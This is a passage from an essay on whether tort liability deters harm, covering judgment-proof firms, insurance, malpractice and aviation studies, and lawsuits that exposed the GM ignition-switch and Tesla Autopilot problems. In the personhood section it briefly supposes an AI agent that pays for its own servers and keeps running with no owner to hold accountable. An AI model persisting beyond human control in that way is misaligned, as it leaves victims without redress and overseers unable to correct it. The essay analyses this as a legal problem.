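Courts could in theory compensate for missing claims by raising damages. If a company pays only one victim in forty, it would have to pay her forty times her loss to bear the full cost of the injuries it causes. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe an experiment in which students playing a cooperation game could sometimes claim damages from players who harmed them. Cooperation still declined when damages equaled the harm. Liability helped only when claims were likely enough or damages were three times the normal rate.

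### A company with $4 million

A company also can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a start-up with $4 million in assets runs taxis with the same tracking fault. The ten injuries produce $10 million in claims, but the company can lose only its $4 million. The $8 million repair would therefore cost it more than the claims would, even if every victim sued and won.

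The problem is worse for rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a faulty update makes many of the start-up's cars crash at once, causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $500,000 a year and removes the risk is worth buying. But the start-up expects to lose only 1 percent of $4 million, or $40,000 a year.

In Shavell's model, injurers with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and care increases with wealth. A negligence rule leads to somewhat more care, because an injurer who takes proper care avoids liability, and this can be worthwhile even for one who could not pay for the whole harm. Limited assets also encourage activities that should not take place. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

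He considers several remedies. The law can require a minimum level of assets, but this also excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. It can make a parent company or employer pay, which works if that party has money and can control the injurer. Or a regulator can require specific safeguards, if it knows which ones are needed. Regulation still leaves companies too willing to do risky things, because a company that follows the rules does not pay for the remaining harm.

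### Insurance

Another remedy is to make the start-up buy liability insurance, which it probably would not buy voluntarily. Full cover against the faulty update would cost about $1 million a year at a fair price, and $960,000 of that would pay for losses that the start-up could otherwise leave to its victims.

Once the start-up is insured, its incentive to take care depends on the premium. If the insurer charges $1 million whatever the start-up does, the $500,000 safeguard saves it nothing. If the insurer can verify the safeguard and waives the premium in return, the safeguard saves the start-up $1 million, so it buys it. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot. Without observation, compulsory cover is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured company still has some reason to be careful with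 its own assets at risk.

Insurers can check safety equipment more easily than behaviour. Shavell contrasts installing a safety device with training a nuclear plant's operators. Software testing probably falls in between, because an insurer can run its own tests but may not know what the engineers decided to ignore.

Insurers do not always check how their clients behave. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite research by Baker and Griffith, who found that insurers covering company executives against shareholder lawsuits did not monitor the companies' behavior. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging precedent, in which insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity.

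According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) now falls under insurance policies that do not mention AI, and insurers have not factored it into their premiums. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

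Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems before covering them, use the scores to set premiums, and keep monitoring the systems afterwards. They also suggest that insurers require a technical report on the causes of an incident before settling a major claim, which would produce information as well as an incentive to be careful. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market, but the reasoning is consistent with Shavell's. However, AI systems change so quickly that data on past losses soon go out of date.

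### Making the AI system pay

Some proposals would make the AI system itself liable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful, without first deciding whether a machine is conscious. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue.

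Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not come forward and settle the claim, the court can have the ship sold. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

Holding the agent itself liable could compensate the victim and stop the agent from doing more harm, but it is less clear that it would deter anything. The threat of a ship's arrest makes its owner take more care, because the owner wants to keep the ship and can tell the captain what to do. Fining a driverless taxi would work the same way if the company that can repair its software paid the fine.

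An ownerless agent has no person behind it whom the threat of a penalty could make more careful. The agent itself might respond to the threat if it could predict the penalty and had been built or trained to protect its funds. This is possible for a system that plans ahead, but a legislature would be unwise to count on it. If the agent doesn't respond, the penalty has to fall on people who can still change what they do, such as the developers who release these agents or the companies that rent them servers.

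Personhood could even weaken deterrence. If an agent's liability replaced its developer's, a developer could release thousands of agents with $1,000 each, all judgment-proof from the start. The law could apply Shavell's remedies here too, by requiring each agent to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance, or by making the developer pay whatever the agent cannot.

### Markets and regulators

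Even where liability works as intended, it may add little to companies' existing incentives. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that customers already avoid products they believe to be dangerous and regulators already set safety standards for many products, so only the additional safety that liability produces should count in its favour. They think this addition is often small for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, whose defects attract attention. They report that studies of several such products found no measurable improvement in safety from liability.

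Paying a victim one dollar through the liability system costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average, and many victims already have insurance that covers some of their losses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth having for products where market forces and regulation are strong.

Market pressure makes businesses careful only if customers know how risky each business is, as Shavell showed in 1980 with the example of restaurants. Even without liability, restaurants have to be clean to keep customers who know how likely each one is to poison them. But when diners know only the average risk, a cleaner restaurant cannot charge more for its meals, so restaurants have no reason to make the effort. Some of what customers know about dangerous products presumably comes from lawsuits, so abolishing liability could also weaken the market pressure that is supposed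 to replace it.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the evidence for Polinsky and Shavell's position "surprisingly scant". They describe it as anecdotes about products that lost sales, a few inconclusive studies and some economic theory. They doubt that any body of law could survive if it had to prove its benefits to the standard applied here to products liability. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much and ignore the basic principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer accountable.

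The objection about evidence is a good reason not to abolish product liability, but it does not show that liability makes products safer. The studies in the next section address that question more directly. The appeal to principle is about what victims are owed, and Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is about customers. They say the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. A taxi passenger can switch to a safer company, but the cyclist, who was never a customer, cannot. Some passengers might even prefer a taxi that brakes less often for cyclists.

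## What happened where liability was reduced

Legislatures have often cut liability for some people or products and left it unchanged for others, and researchers have compared the accident records of the two groups. If the threat of lawsuits makes people careful, accidents should become more common where liability was cut.

Suppose a state limits the damages injured patients can recover, and injuries in its hospitals then rise from 100 to 108 per 10,000 admissions. Over the same period, they rise from 90 to 93 in states that didn't change their laws. Researchers subtract the other states' increase of 3 from this state's increase of 8 and attribute the remaining 5 to the new law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law, injuries in the state would have risen by as much as they did in the other states, which nobody can observe.

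*Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (Schwartz, 1994) reviewed the evidence then available and concluded that tort law deters a significant amount of dangerous conduct, but considerably less than economic models predict. Schwartz also warned against generalising about all of tort law, because people differ in the reasons they have to be careful apart from liability. A driver who speeds may kill herself, and a doctor has a professional duty to do no harm, but a manufacturer is in no physical danger from the defective products it sells.

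### Drivers under no-fault insurance

Under no-fault car insurance, crash victims claim compensation from an insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and the driver at fault no longer owes damages for losses the insurance covers. Several American states and the Canadian province of Quebec adopted such schemes from the 1970s, and New Zealand adopted a broader one. If liability had made drivers more careful, crashes should have increased in these places.

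According to van Rooij and Brownlee, who summarise two reviews of this research, six studies found that fatal accidents increased by between 2 and 15 percent under no-fault insurance, and five found no effect. No study in the two reviews seems to have found a clear decrease. If no-fault insurance made no difference, chance should have produced some apparent decreases as well as increases, so the pattern is evidence that liability deters drivers. The evidence is weak, however, because researchers may have been less inclined to publish a decrease they could not explain.

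The study with the widest range of accident types, by Heaton and Helland in 2008, found that no-fault laws had no effect on accident rates. In a Jotwell review, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom notes that some researchers found marked increases in deaths in Quebec and New Zealand, while others, using more sophisticated statistics, found no effect in American data. The difference might be real, because American no-fault laws generally still allow badly injured people to sue, whereas the schemes in Quebec and New Zealand replaced lawsuits almost entirely. But with only two such places to study, it is hard to separate the effect of the insurance law from other changes on their roads.

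Drivers are also a poor test of whether liability deters carelessness. Even where their liability is reduced, they can be fined for speeding, lose their licences or be hurt in a crash, so liability may add little to their reasons for driving carefully.

### Caps on damages for injured patients

Researchers have studied medical malpractice more than any other field of tort law, mostly because American states keep changing the rules. A common reform caps noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and other losses that have no market price.

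Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005. According to Jotwell's 2015 review of an earlier draft, they compared the five states with 26 others that imposed no caps in those years and estimated an increase of 10 to 15 percent across a broad range of avoidable injuries. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not perceptibly rise.

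Zabinski and Black measure safety using hospital billing records, which leave out some injuries. They also concede that some other change in health care or regulation could have caused the increase in injuries. Still, the results were quite consistent across the five states and across kinds of injury, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Most other researchers have found no such effect. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a 2019 review by Agarwal, Gupta and Gupta that covers eight studies of caps on noneconomic damages and the quality of care. Six found no association. One found lower mortality after caps among patients aged 45 to 65. The remaining study, Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2006), found a 6 percent increase in preventable complications of childbirth, which Van Rooij and Brownlee mistakenly report as a decrease.

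Currie and MacLeod used American birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to study caps and changes to joint and several liability, often called the deep-pockets rule. Under that rule, a patient injured by several defendants can collect all of her damages from any one of them, even one only slightly at fault. A hospital may therefore pay for a doctor's mistake, or a doctor for a nurse's. The reforms let a patient collect all of her damages only from a defendant who bore at least half of the responsibility.

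| Outcome | After caps on noneconomic damages | After limits on the deep-pockets rule |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | About 5 percent more | About 7 percent fewer |
| Preventable complications | 6 percent more | 13 percent fewer |
| Complications that doctors can seldom prevent, such as breech birth | No effect | No effect |
| Low scores on a health test given to newborns | No effect | No effect |

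Businesses lobby for both damage caps and limits on the deep-pockets rule as tort reform, but the two had opposite effects on patients. Currie and MacLeod argue that a cap reduces what a careless doctor stands to lose, while limiting the deep-pockets rule makes each doctor answer more for her own mistakes and less for other people's. This fits the economic theory of liability. Researchers who lump all tort reforms together may find no effect because the opposite effects cancel out.

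Breech births and similar complications showed no effect, which is reassuring because a general change in obstetrics or record-keeping would probably have affected them too. But states often passed several reforms together, and the estimate for caps changes considerably when Currie and MacLeod omit the other reforms from the calculation.

Insurers pay nearly all malpractice claims, and a doctor's premium usually depends on her specialty and location, not on her own record. Currie and MacLeod suggest that doctors still respond to changes in liability because they care more about being sued than about the size of the award. A lawsuit takes up time and causes distress, and any payment goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. A cap matters to doctors mainly because lawyers bring fewer cases when there is less money to win. If this is right, part of the deterrence comes from other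 people finding out what the doctor did.

### What a finding of no effect means

Reviews of the malpractice research mostly conclude that liability does little for patients. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reported that most studies found no association between liability risk and the quality of care, and concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Among 12 studies that used measures such as safety indicators or patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found a significant one in some of their analyses.

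*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with that review, warned that the review might understate the effect of liability because it combined studies of subtle changes in the law with studies of other things, such as insurance premiums. The editorial also observed that doctors often understand the law poorly and do not respond to actual differences in their risk of being sued. Van Rooij and Brownlee mention a comparison in which doctors in Texas feared liability much more than doctors in Denmark and practised more defensively, but knew far less about the law. Doctors who have not noticed a new cap are unlikely to change how they practise because of it.

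The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), covers over 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on noneconomic damages generally did not harm patients. For example, a 2022 study by Panthöfer found that caps led doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics without increasing hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics can prevent. Courtemanche and Garuccio see results like this as evidence of defensive medicine, the practice of ordering unnecessary treatment to avoid being sued. Besides Zabinski and Black, the exceptions they list include a 2012 study by Cotet, which found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would presumably welcome limits on their liability, supported the review financially.

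Courtemanche and Garuccio nonetheless caution that a null result, a finding of no clear effect, can miss a real one. Suppose researchers estimate that a cap increased injuries by 3 percent, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way. They would report no significant effect, though the true increase could be as high as 11 percent. In a state with 1,000 preventable injuries a year, that would mean 110 more. Courtemanche and Garuccio say that such imprecision is particularly common in studies of state laws.

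They also point to a bias that most of these studies do not address. Suppose one state adopts a cap in 2003 and another in 2005. A standard method uses the first state as part of the comparison group for the second. If injuries in the first state are still rising because of its cap, the second state's increase will look normal, and the method will underestimate the effect. This could matter a lot if caps reduce safety gradually, as Zabinski and Black found.

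The standard of care that the law requires of doctors may matter more than how much they have to pay for falling short of it. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found no decline in quality after caps on damages, but they did find evidence that treatment improved when states held doctors to higher clinical standards. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement occurred only in areas where care had been relatively poor. This suggests that malpractice law can improve care by setting clinical standards, at least where doctors were not already meeting them.

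### Doctors whom soldiers could not sue

Caps leave most of a doctor's liability in place. Liability was reduced further in the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue over negligent care. Their family members could sue over treatment at the same hospitals, and everyone could sue over treatment at civilian hospitals.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients to go elsewhere, often to civilian hospitals. Soldiers treated there gained the right to sue, which their families had always had. If treatment changed more for soldiers than for their families, the right to sue was a likely reason. Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

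This is some of the best evidence against the idea that liability makes doctors safer, but Frakes and Gruber themselves call it "suggestive". Soldiers tend to be young and fit, so worse care may seldom kill them or send them back to hospital. Doctors at military hospitals also treated patients who could sue, such as soldiers' spouses, and few would practice differently when treating soldiers.

In childbirth, by contrast, Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesareans and treated mothers more intensively when the mothers could not sue. Again they found no measurable harm. The increase in caesareans agrees with Currie and MacLeod's result that caps increased them. Currie and MacLeod think that doctors do many unnecessary caesareans because the operation pays better and takes less time than vaginal delivery,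 and that fear of liability restrains them. Pay may matter less to military doctors, who are on salary, but time could still matter.

The finding of no measurable harm also depends on what researchers count as harm. A caesarean is major surgery that can cause infections and impair fertility. If immunity leads to more caesareans without making mothers or babies healthier, the mothers are arguably worse off even when they recover normally.

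### Aircraft more than 18 years old

In 1994 the US General Aviation Revitalization Act exempted manufacturers of small aircraft, those with fewer than 20 seats, from product liability for any aircraft more than 18 years old. The exemption immediately applied to about two-thirds of the fleet, and accidents then became less common.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, attribute the decrease to the behaviour of pilots and owners. Suppose a crash would cost $1 million and an extra inspection would reduce the chance of one by 1 in 1,000, which makes the inspection worth $1,000. An owner who expects the manufacturer to pay half the loss gains only $500 from the inspection, so he will not buy it for $700, but he will if he expects to bear the whole loss himself. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else will bear part of the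 loss.

Reducing a manufacturer's liability normally makes users more careful and manufacturers less careful, so accidents could rise or fall. These effects are hard to separate, but the 1994 law makes it possible to study the users alone, because the manufacturers had designed and built the exempted aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them.

Helland and Tabarrok compared older and younger aircraft before and after the law, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft and data from 1982 to 2003. They adjusted for how accident rates change with age. An aircraft had a 0.74 percent chance of an accident each year, and the exemption reduced that chance by about 11 percent. They found an almost identical decrease when they looked only at aircraft that turned 18 after 1994. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as expected.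 A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 suggested a decrease of about 15 percent, but this was not statistically significant.

The law prevented roughly 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year, according to the study. Pilots of exempted aircraft were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They also flew 67 percent less at night on the main estimate, though that figure rests on survey data from only two years after the law. The accident results were consistent across several tests, which makes this one of the more convincing studies of liability. Still, it is a little surprising that pilots, who already risked their lives in a crash, would respond to losing the right to sue.

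Some of the improvement came from people giving up flights, as the reduction in night flying suggests. Those people were safer, but they also lost the benefits of flying. Similarly, if cyclists stopped riding after dusk because no one would pay for their injuries, they would break fewer hips but lose their evening rides.

The study does not show that manufacturers build equally safe products without liability. To test that, researchers would have to look at aircraft designed after 1994, whose manufacturers knew from the start that their liability would end after 18 years. Even that would be a limited test, because a dangerous design usually causes some accidents well before the 18 years are up.

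### Tort reform and accidental deaths

Lower liability could also save lives. If a manufacturer of smoke alarms or medicines expects fewer lawsuits, it can charge less, and more people can afford its products. Doctors may also move to states where they are less likely to be sued. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, tested whether such benefits outweigh any harm from people taking less care.

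Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, across American states from 1981 to 2000. Four liability reforms were associated with fewer deaths. Two others, which changed the collateral source rule, were associated with more. Under that rule, a defendant owes full damages even if the victim's own insurance has already covered part of the loss. The reforms let courts deduct the insurance payments or let juries hear about them, so some injurers paid nothing. On balance, Rubin and Shepherd associate the six reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

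The table gives their main estimates and what happens to them when the calculation allows each state its own long-term trend.

| Reform | Change in death rate | Deaths, 1981–2000 | Change in death rate with state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −5,242 | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | −11,798 | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | −16,841 | +0.1% |
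| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −9,060 | −1.7% |
| Courts deduct insurance payments | +4.7% | +14,160 | +3.6% |
| Juries hear about insurance payments | +2.4% | +4,468 | −1.2% |

Accounting for state trends weakens the support for the figure of 24,000. The largest estimated reduction in deaths, from limits on product liability, disappears. Only two estimates remain statistically distinguishable from zero. Deaths fall after caps on noneconomic damages, though this result is significant only by a lenient standard, and they rise where courts deduct insurance payments, the reform most likely to leave an injurer with nothing to pay.

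Some of the original estimates are also hard to believe. The largest decrease in death rates, almost 5 percent, followed limits on the interest that accrues on damages before a court awards them. The deaths in question were mostly falls, poisonings, drownings, suffocations and fires, and few of the people who might have prevented them can have been thinking about interest rules. It seems more likely that the states that passed these limits were already becoming safer for other reasons. Rubin and Shepherd say that they cannot tell which mechanism produced their results. (Their conclusion also contains a sentence saying that tort reforms increase accidental deaths. This contradicts the rest of the article and is evidently a slip.)

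### Directors with liability insurance

The clearest evidence that liability deters comes from studies of company directors, who may owe shareholders damages for decisions that harm the company. Many companies buy insurance that pays these damages for the directors. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe seven studies in which companies with this insurance, or with more of it, took greater risks or performed worse.

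One study looked at 72 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1992 and 1996. The more insurance a company's managers had bought around the time of the sale, the worse its shares did over the next three years. The researchers inferred that managers who expected to be selling overpriced shares had protected themselves against the lawsuits that would follow. Another study found that companies whose directors had insurance were more likely to overpay when buying other companies, and several more found that such companies were more likely to have to correct their published earnings.

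These results may mean that insurance makes directors reckless, which would mean that liability had been restraining them. Or directors who already plan to take risks may buy more insurance, in which case the insurance doesn't cause the risk-taking. The study of share sales fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Both explanations imply that directors take the prospect of a lawsuit seriously, but only the first implies that it makes them behave better.

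Directors may be easier to deter than doctors or drivers. They make their decisions deliberately, with legal advice, and shareholders who lose money have the means and motive to sue. An engineer who misses a software fault did not make a deliberate decision of this kind, although the managers who set her testing budget may have. All of these studies measured money lost by investors, so none of them shows that liability prevents physical injuries.

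Van Rooij and Brownlee find no conclusive evidence that tort law deters doctors, drivers, manufacturers, polluters or employers, and none that it doesn't. They conclude that "we do not know", except in the case of directors. Studies published since 2021 have not changed that conclusion much. Zabinski and Black strengthened the case that liability protects patients, but Courtemanche and Garuccio's review weakens it.

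### From less liability to none

Most of the reforms only modestly reduced an already weak incentive, so these results do not show that removing liability altogether would be harmless. So few patients injured by negligence file a claim, for example, that many doctors will hardly notice if a cap reduces the number a little further.

Incentives may have no effect until they reach a certain strength. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite research on crime in which punishment began to deter only when offenders had at least a 25 to 40 percent chance of receiving it. It is uncertain whether tort law has a similar threshold. If it does, reducing liability that is already low would change little, while making liability much more certain could prevent many injuries. Few researchers have been able to study such an increase, because legislatures have mostly reduced liability.

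Other forms of accountability also remained after the reforms. Federal agencies kept investigating crashes of old aircraft after 1994, and Helland and Tabarrok took their accident data from those agencies. Doctors in states with caps could still lose a lawsuit and appear in the federal database. These studies therefore measure the effect of reducing liability while other institutions remain, which differs from the situation of a driverless taxi company that nobody could sue, question or fine.

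There is also little evidence about manufacturers, who resemble the taxi company more than doctors or drivers do. Helland and Tabarrok, citing a 2004 survey, count only four empirical studies of product liability since 1978. An older review described by van Rooij and Brownlee found two and could draw no useful conclusion from them. The best study of a product, the one on small aircraft, deliberately holds the manufacturer's behaviour constant. Its result depends on pilots who could avoid flying at night or pay for another inspection. A cyclist can wear a helmet or avoid certain streets but can't inspect an approaching taxi's software.

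Comparisons between states also miss the benefits of safety information that spreads across state borders. Schwartz observed that lawsuits can uncover and publicise a danger, and that customers and regulators may then react. If a lawsuit in Ohio reveals that a drug is dangerous, doctors in Texas can stop prescribing it too, even if Texas has made such lawsuits much harder to bring. Patients in both states become safer, so a researcher comparing the states would find no difference to attribute to the lawsuit. If every state restricted such lawsuits at once, Texas would lose that warning as well.

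## How lawsuits bring hidden safety information to light

Doctors in Texas can learn of a danger from a lawsuit in Ohio only if someone finds it in the manufacturer's files and someone publishes it. American tort law gives private lawyers a reason to search those files and the legal power to do so, but it does much less to get the results published.

Suppose the injured cyclist's claim against the taxi company is worth $1 million. Her lawyer works for a contingency fee, so he gets a share of what she recovers, say a third, and nothing if she loses. He must pay $100,000 himself for an expert to analyse the tracking software. Since his fee would be about $333,000, hiring the expert makes sense if it raises the chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. If he represents ten cyclists injured by the same fault, the same analysis helps with all ten claims, and it only needs to raise the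 chance of winning each one by more than 3 points. Lawyers therefore have good reason to look for other victims, and they may notice a pattern that no single victim could see.

After filing the lawsuit, the lawyer can use discovery, the stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. He can demand documents, send written questions, inspect physical objects and take depositions, which means questioning witnesses under oath before the trial. The cyclist's lawyer would ask for the sensor log, earlier bug reports about lost tracks and any messages about whether to fix those bugs.

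A company that refuses to turn over records in a lawsuit risks penalties from the court. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family suing Tesla over the death of their 19-year-old daughter. The family asked a Florida court for sanctions that would end the case, saying Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

Other people can then use what the lawyer and his experts find. A regulator can press for a recall, journalists can warn the public, and other victims can sue with evidence that someone else paid to collect. Those lawsuits make the company more likely to have to pay for the injuries it causes, so disclosure can also strengthen deterrence.

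### Why regulators need the help

According to Jotwell's review, *Information for the Common Good in Mass Torts* (Burch and Lahav, 2021) argues that lawsuits promote safety by triggering disclosures as well as by making defendants pay. In one of its examples, a lawsuit over hamburgers contaminated with E. coli ultimately led to new federal standards for cooking meat.

Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer, at least when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge the risk. In the 2007 published version, she writes that people who sue are generally more eager and better able than agencies to get this information. An agency must spread a fixed budget across many products, while a contingency-fee lawyer can stake a large sum on one.

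The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has called information from private lawsuits an important resource, because some defects might injure dozens or even hundreds of people before the agency hears of them. A Reuters investigation reprinted by Claims Journal found that the complaints and reports that regulators depend on are often full of mistakes, and that companies regularly ignore their duty to report.

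The best-known example is tobacco. Lawsuits against cigarette companies revealed who in the industry had known about the dangers of smoking and when they had known, and waves of regulation followed.

The opioid lawsuits fit Wagner's argument less well. The most useful information they released showed where each prescription painkiller came from and where it was sold, which let journalists and researchers identify the companies that shipped the most pills to the worst-affected towns. But the data came from a confidential government database, so the regulator already had them. A protective order, which bars the parties from sharing what they learn in discovery, kept the data secret during the litigation until newspapers won an appeal.

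These examples show that lawsuits can reveal serious dangers, but not how often this happens. Scholars remember the cases that produced a scandal, and nobody has counted the ones where discovery found nothing new or where the danger would soon have become public anyway.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) knew in 2004, before it began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, that the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. Safety Research & Strategies' *Why Civil Litigation Matters to Safety* explains that this cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. In 2005, GM rejected a stronger switch as "not an acceptable business case". According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), the stronger part would have cost less than a dollar more per car, plus $400,000 to retool the production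 lines.

The engineer responsible for the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, approved a stronger version in 2006 but kept the old part number. The stronger switch made later cars safer, but GM's parts records didn't show why. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a GM investigator who noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. DeGiorgio denied making a change when asked in 2009.

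Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway, and her parents sued GM. Mark Hood, an engineer working on their case, compared an original ignition switch with a newer one. The newer switch had the same part number but a longer spring and plunger, which made the key harder to move by accident. NBC News' *GM Changed Ignition Part Without Telling Drivers, Regulators* reports that when the Meltons' lawyer questioned the engineer responsible for the switch at a 2013 deposition, he agreed that any such change had been made without his knowledge and authorisation.

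Hood discovered the change by comparing the two switches. The documents and testimony alone might not have revealed it, since the part number concealed the change and DeGiorgio denied it. The change was news to GM as well, where apparently nobody had known who approved the new part until the Meltons sued. According to Thompson (2014), the supplier provided emails that dated the change during the last phase of GM's own investigation, which ended in late 2013.

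GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013. In December it was trying to order hundreds of thousands of replacement switches, but it did not announce a recall until February 2014. Insurance Journal (2014) points out that the law gives carmakers five days to report a safety defect. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars. (Burch and Lahav give a figure of 8.7 million vehicles, which presumably includes later recalls for related problems.)

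GM linked 13 deaths to the switch in June 2014. The count rose to 32 by November, and reached 124 deaths and 275 injuries as GM's compensation fund processed claims.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* says that he blamed engineering ignorance and bureaucratic delay, not a deliberate cover-up, and that GM forced out 15 employees. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that staff focused on the cost of a repair because they did not understand that the switch was a safety defect. In terms of the Hand formula, they knew the burden of the precaution but badly underestimated the expected loss.

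In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, complains that the inquiry examined 41 million documents but none about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. It also says the report ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled cars, which GM had reported to NHTSA. Many of those claims may have had nothing to do with the switch. Still, they suggest that the regulator had plenty of data and mainly lacked the explanation that Hood found.

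The threat of liability did little to speed up the repair. GM's lawyers had received warnings that juries might award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, but the company still did not recall the cars. The lawsuit was more useful for finding the cause than for making GM careful beforehand.

The Melton case could have been even more useful, but in December 2011 the judge signed a protective order, agreed to by both sides, that stopped the parents from telling other drivers what they had found. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) cites a former chief counsel of NHTSA who said that the order "stymied" the agency, which could otherwise have acted sooner. The judge justified the order by saying that litigation does not exist to regulate GM. The order can explain only the last part of the delay, however, because GM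 had known about the problem since 2004 and could have told the regulator at any time.

### Do defendants learn from being sued?

GM learned something about its own cars from the Meltons' expert. Joanna Schwartz, a UCLA law professor (not the Schwartz who reviewed the deterrence research in 1994), has studied whether hospitals and police departments also learn from lawsuits.

*A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013) draws on a survey of hospital staff responsible for managing risk and improving patient safety, and on interviews with 35 people in such jobs. More than 95 percent of the hospitals in the study used information from lawsuits in their safety work. A hospital's internal reports depend on doctors and nurses noticing mistakes and admitting them, and fear of lawsuits may make them less willing to speak up. A patient's claim can reveal a mistake that nobody reported,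 and the evidence collected for the case may explain how it happened.

This is encouraging, but the hospitals described their own practices, and the study did not measure whether fewer patients were injured as a result. Lawsuits also give hospitals a distorted sample of their mistakes, because so few injured patients sue.

In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz found that senior police officials rarely had much useful information about lawsuits against their officers. A city's lawyers can defend a case and pay a settlement out of city funds without anyone at the department studying what the officer did.

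In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she then looked at five departments that did pay attention to lawsuits. They learned of misconduct allegations that had not reached them through complaints or officers' own reports, and sometimes found details that internal investigators had missed. The information was useful to departments that had arranged for someone to read it. The taxi company could easily make the same mistake as the departments that didn't pay attention, if its lawyers settled with the cyclist and never told the engineers who maintain the tracking software.

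### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay alert, also shows the value of discovery. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

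The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data about the crash. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The data included a record of what the cameras and software had registered before the impact, and showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then found the copy on its servers. It denied having hidden the data deliberately.

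Without a lawsuit, the plaintiffs would have had little reason to pay for this work and no court in which to challenge Tesla's answer. They were also lucky that the computer's memory had survived. If a driverless taxi sends its log to the company and then overwrites its own copy, an injured cyclist will have nothing to check the company's answer against.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

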